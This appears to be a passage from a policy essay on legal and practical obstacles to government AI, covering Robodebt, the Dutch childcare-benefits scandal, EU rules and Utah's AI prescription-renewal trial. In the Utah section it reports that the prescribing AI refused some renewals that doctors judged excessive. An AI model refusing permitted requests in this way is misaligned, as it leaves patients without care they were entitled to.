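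Some delays are part of the formal process. Pahlka cites a GAO finding that agencies take an average of four years to make a rule through notice and comment, in which they publish a draft and respond to the public's objections. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required agencies to consult the public about some uses of AI, and it alluded to notice and comment without requiring it for every tool. Pahlka feared that cautious officials would choose notice and comment even for a tool that would be out of date within months. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so her prediction was never fully tested. Agencies can also use faster procedures, as GSA did when it issued its AI clause as policy.

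### Obstacles that do bind

Other legal obstacles are real. The US Privacy Act of 1974 generally stops a federal agency from sharing a person's records without consent unless an exception applies. A 1988 amendment covers computer matching, in which agencies compare databases to find, for example, people who claim a benefit while earning a salary. Even with a more accurate model, the agencies need a written agreement first, and they normally can't cut someone's benefit because of a match until they have checked the information independently and given the person a chance to dispute it.

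Privacy rules can also clash with other duties. In 2021 Biden ordered agencies to assess whether their programmes were fair to different racial groups. Pahlka notes that 21 of 25 agencies reported serious problems with the data they needed, and largely blames older laws that limit what agencies may collect and share. But changing the law wouldn't solve every data problem. *Responsible AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (Nikiforova, Lnenicka and colleagues, 2025) identifies 13 data-related challenges for government AI, based on a review of 43 studies and consultation with 21 experts. Several, such as poor data quality and inadequate infrastructure, would remain even if agencies could share everything.

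Courts sometimes stop a system altogether. In February 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the law behind SyRI, a system that combined records from several Dutch agencies to flag people who might be committing benefit fraud. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but held that the law violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders couldn't check how the system chose people.

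The duties to give reasons and hear appeals can also be obstacles. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that the government must offer a hearing before it stops someone's welfare payments. A tribunal needs the reason the agency actually relied on, which an explanation drafted by AI may not give, even if it is fluent.

Sometimes it is unclear whether there is a decision to challenge. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive interest on a tax debt. Two of the three judges held that the tax office had made no decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one.

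EU data protection law limits decisions that a computer makes alone if they seriously affect someone. Having a person make the final decision may not be enough to avoid this limit. In the SCHUFA case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a company's credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it. A benefits office that almost always follows a risk score could face the same argument.

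Health care has two more obstacles. Software that diagnoses or treats patients may need approval as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) grants in the United States. Separate state laws limit who may practise medicine. An AI that helps a radiologist read scans mostly avoids the licensing problem because a licensed doctor signs the report, but an AI that prescribes drugs by itself faces both obstacles.

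The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" uses, such as deciding who gets public benefits. Suppliers must manage risks, keep records and design the system so that people can oversee it. Public bodies must assign oversight to people with the right training and authority, and assess how the system could affect people's rights.

These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU has since agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Older systems that public authorities use have until August 2030 to comply. The Act doesn't apply to military systems. A tool that performs only a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents, can also fall outside the high-risk category. European law therefore restricts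 AI less when it does small tasks around a decision than when it makes the decision itself.

### Robodebt

The best argument for these obstacles is what happened when governments automated decisions without proper checks. From 2015 to 2019, Australia used its Robodebt scheme to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. The scheme compared the fortnightly earnings people had reported with their annual income in tax records. If the two didn't match and the person couldn't explain why, the system spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt.

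Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and correctly claims benefits for the other half. Their annual income is 13 × A$2,000, or A$26,000. Averaged over all 26 fortnights, that is:

A$26,000/26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

The person now appears to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, when they actually earned nothing, and gets a bill. To dispute it, they might need payslips from a job they had left years earlier. Previously, officials had often obtained this evidence from employers.

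Robodebt used simple arithmetic rather than AI. It lacked a legal basis because entitlement depended on what people earned in each fortnight, and average earnings didn't prove that anyone owed money. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method didn't appear to fit the law. From 2017 some tribunal members ruled against it, and the department didn't appeal. The rulings helped some people who had challenged their debts, but they were unpublished and didn't bind anyone else, so the scheme continued.

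The government conceded a test case in November 2019. In a later class action, the Federal Court found that the government had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million of it. The government refunded the money, paid A$112 million in compensation and agreed in 2025 to pay another A$475 million.

A royal commission reported on the Robodebt scheme in 2023 and recommended a legal framework for automated decisions. The government began consulting on one in November 2024. As the commission had recommended, it also brought back the Administrative Review Council, which monitors how well the system for challenging government decisions works. Australia replaced its main appeals tribunal in 2024 too, but this was not solely a response to Robodebt. The government had announced the change before the commission reported, mainly because of concerns about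 political appointments.

### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office paid parents a benefit to help with childcare costs. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of mistakes or fraud. Lacking Dutch nationality could raise a family's score. Staff reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand but didn't know why the model had picked them, so their review was a poor check on the model.

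The model was only part of the scandal. Officials treated many parents as fraudsters because of small errors, such as a missing signature, and demanded that they repay a whole year's benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros. Nobody properly checked whether the demand was proportionate to the mistake.

For years the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted that the law required this all-or-nothing approach. In October 2019 it ruled that the tax office could ask for less. Officials and judges had enforced a harsher rule than the law required. This resembles Pahlka's cascade of rigidity, but here the rigid reading harmed the public instead of delaying a project.

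The government has recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. After a parliamentary inquiry, the cabinet resigned in January 2021. The government offered each affected parent at least €30,000, and parliament changed the law so that officials could make exceptions for hardship. The Netherlands also set up a public register of government algorithms and, in 2023, gave its data protection authority the job of coordinating their supervision.

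The official inquiries leave little doubt that these failures led to central reforms. For most successful tools, the evidence of such influence is weaker. But Robodebt and the Dutch system were national schemes rather than edge uses, and the reforms mainly compensated victims and restricted what officials could do. Neither government made it easier to hire technologists or buy software in response. If a failed edge use of AI prompts reform, that reform may well make the next edge use harder.

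### When there is nobody to do the review

Many of these safeguards depend on someone having time to look at each case. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, reports on an October 2026 conference where Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, said the department no longer had the staff or contract support to keep a person in the loop. He said AI tools would have to do the work and report back afterwards.

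Rojas wanted safeguards, including "minimal privileges" for AI agents, continuous monitoring of the department's networks, and more regulation. He seems to have had IT work in mind rather than decisions about farm payments. Not all officials agree with him. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, told the same conference that people should stay in the loop.

Still, a shortage of reviewers would weaken any rule that depends on review. Suppose an AI drafts 2,000 decisions a day and a proper check takes three minutes. Checking them all would take 100 hours a day, or more than 13 people working seven and a half hours each. With only four reviewers, each decision would get 54 seconds, but the records would still show that a person had approved it.

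An office in this position could give AI only as many decisions as its reviewers can check, or it could check a random sample. Sampling works well for finding common errors, and it may be enough for network maintenance, where staff can reverse many mistakes. But it doesn't help a family whose benefit is stopped by mistake if their case isn't in the sample. Lawmakers who want to require human review of decisions like that have to pay for enough reviewers to do it.

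### Utah's exemption for AI prescriptions

Utah has created a legal way for edge use to lead to new law. In 2024 its legislature set up the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily relax a state rule for one company if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. The main aim, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, is to gather evidence on whether the rule should change. Only the legislature, or the agency through rulemaking, can change the rule permanently.

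The best-known exemption went to Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions. Residents have been able to use it since January 2026, and it covers about 190 medicines at $4 a renewal, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The AI verifies the patient's identity and existing prescription, asks about their health, and either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances.

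In the first phase, a doctor reviews each recommended renewal before it goes to a pharmacist. The AI can send renewals directly once it has met the agreed standards and the state approves. The original agreement required 250 renewals in total before this step, but the state later changed that to 250 in each group of medicines.

Even 250 perfect renewals would leave a lot of uncertainty. If the AI makes serious errors at a rate *r*, and the errors are independent, then:

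chance of seeing no serious error in 250 renewals = (1 − *r*)²⁵⁰

When *r* is 1.2%, the chance of a perfect record is still about 5%, so a perfect record could not confidently rule out one serious error in about every 85 renewals. That error rate may be tolerable for an allergy spray but not for a heart drug, so the state was right to stop counting all medicines together. It also removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the list.

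Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. Overall, at least one doctor supported renewal 97% of the time, but the second reviews could only raise the agreement rate because they were limited to cases the first doctor had not approved. The doctors also worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review.

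The AI seems to have been cautious. It declined to renew in 28% of cases, and doctors considered 31% of those refusals (about 9% of all requests) excessive. The company can adjust the system to approve more requests, but the adjusted system would need new testing.

Patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, according to Nonalgorithmic, which cites data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the radio station KUER published. That is about a quarter at most, far below the 72% that the AI had earlier recommended for renewal. The two figures may count different things, since some patients probably gave up partway or moved to a doctor. If only completed renewals count towards the threshold of 250, at most two groups of medicines could have reached it by the end of September.

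There is also little evidence yet that patients are better off. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months into the trial, mentions no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits. The state had postponed most measurements of benefit until it knew more about safety, which is sensible but means the trial can't yet support the timing claim.

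### Who can waive what

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the trial only after it had started, and in an April letter asked the state to suspend it immediately. The board argued that renewing a prescription gives a doctor a chance to notice side effects, adjust a dose or stop a drug that no longer works. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) notes that 11 of the board's 14 members signed the letter.

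The state kept the trial going, but a working group of board members now discusses new proposals with the AI office. Other governments could avoid a similar argument by consulting their medical boards before launch.

Utah can't waive federal law, however. In ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the law professor Sara Gerke discusses a newer trial in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne creams to patients who haven't had them before. She asks whether the software is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed FDA approval before the trial began.

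The same question applies to Doctronic, whose executives wouldn't say whether they had sought the FDA's permission, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the agency has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. The FDA seems to be applying the law more loosely than it could, the opposite of what Pahlka describes. A company that relies on this takes a risk, because the FDA could later change its position without any change in the law.

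### From exemption to law

The trial may lead to permanent rules. The Utah Legislature requires the AI office to report its findings and any laws it recommends before 30 November each year. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, sets out four possible models. An AI could work under a doctor's supervision, receive something like a medical licence after a "digital residency", be proven in structured trials, or be monitored for as long as it is used. The first exemptions have already attracted many more applicants, and the office has asked the board to help it assess about 40 new proposals.

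If Utah adopts one of these models, it will be a rare documented case of a specific tool leading to a general rule. But the legislature had to create the exemption programme first, so Utah would be an example of central reform that allowed an edge use, which then led to further reform. The exemption could also delay a permanent law, since the office can extend a 12-month trial twice and companies that already have an exemption have less reason to lobby for a general rule.

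### Capacity or stricter safeguards

Pahlka thinks the main problem with government AI is that agencies lack people who understand both the technology and their own operations. She compares debating how tightly to restrict it to arguing about the safety features of cars without teaching anyone to drive. She accepts that AI needs constraints, but wants lawmakers to ask agencies what is stopping them from doing their jobs and then remove some of those obstacles.

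The existing service isn't always worth protecting either. Pahlka (2024), in *Harnessing AI to Improve Government Services and Customer Experience*, told the US Senate that one in six decisions on eligibility for food aid was substantively wrong. The figure was 44% with procedural mistakes included. A safeguard that keeps out a tool with a lower error rate would harm people too, though they would be harder to identify than the victims of a faulty algorithm.

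Others want stronger proof before agencies use AI agents at all. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, examined more than 1,300 papers on tests for AI agents. They looked for tests that covered whole processes, used realistic public-sector tasks, and measured cost and fairness as well as accuracy, but no test met all their criteria. An agency therefore can't rely on a published score to show that an agent will treat applicants fairly.

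That finding is a good reason for caution, but it also supports Pahlka's call for skilled staff, because an agency without a suitable published test needs them to write its own.

Leaders can ignore correct advice from skilled staff. Australian government lawyers had doubted Robodebt's method before it began. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the Dutch tax office, advised that the office had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. More capacity would not have helped much in either case, because staff had already identified the problem. The victims needed a rule that someone outside the department could enforce before they lost the money, such as the American requirement to check a computer match independently before cutting a benefit.

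Unlike a list of 300 controls, a rule of that kind covers one harmful action and protects an identifiable person, who has good reason to complain if the agency breaks it. But even a narrow rule needs staff who can follow it. When Pahlka worked with California's unemployment agency in 2020, a handful of its 5,000 employees understood individual parts of its computer systems, and nobody understood how the parts worked together. A legal duty to explain every automated decision would have achieved little there until someone at the agency could work out the explanations.
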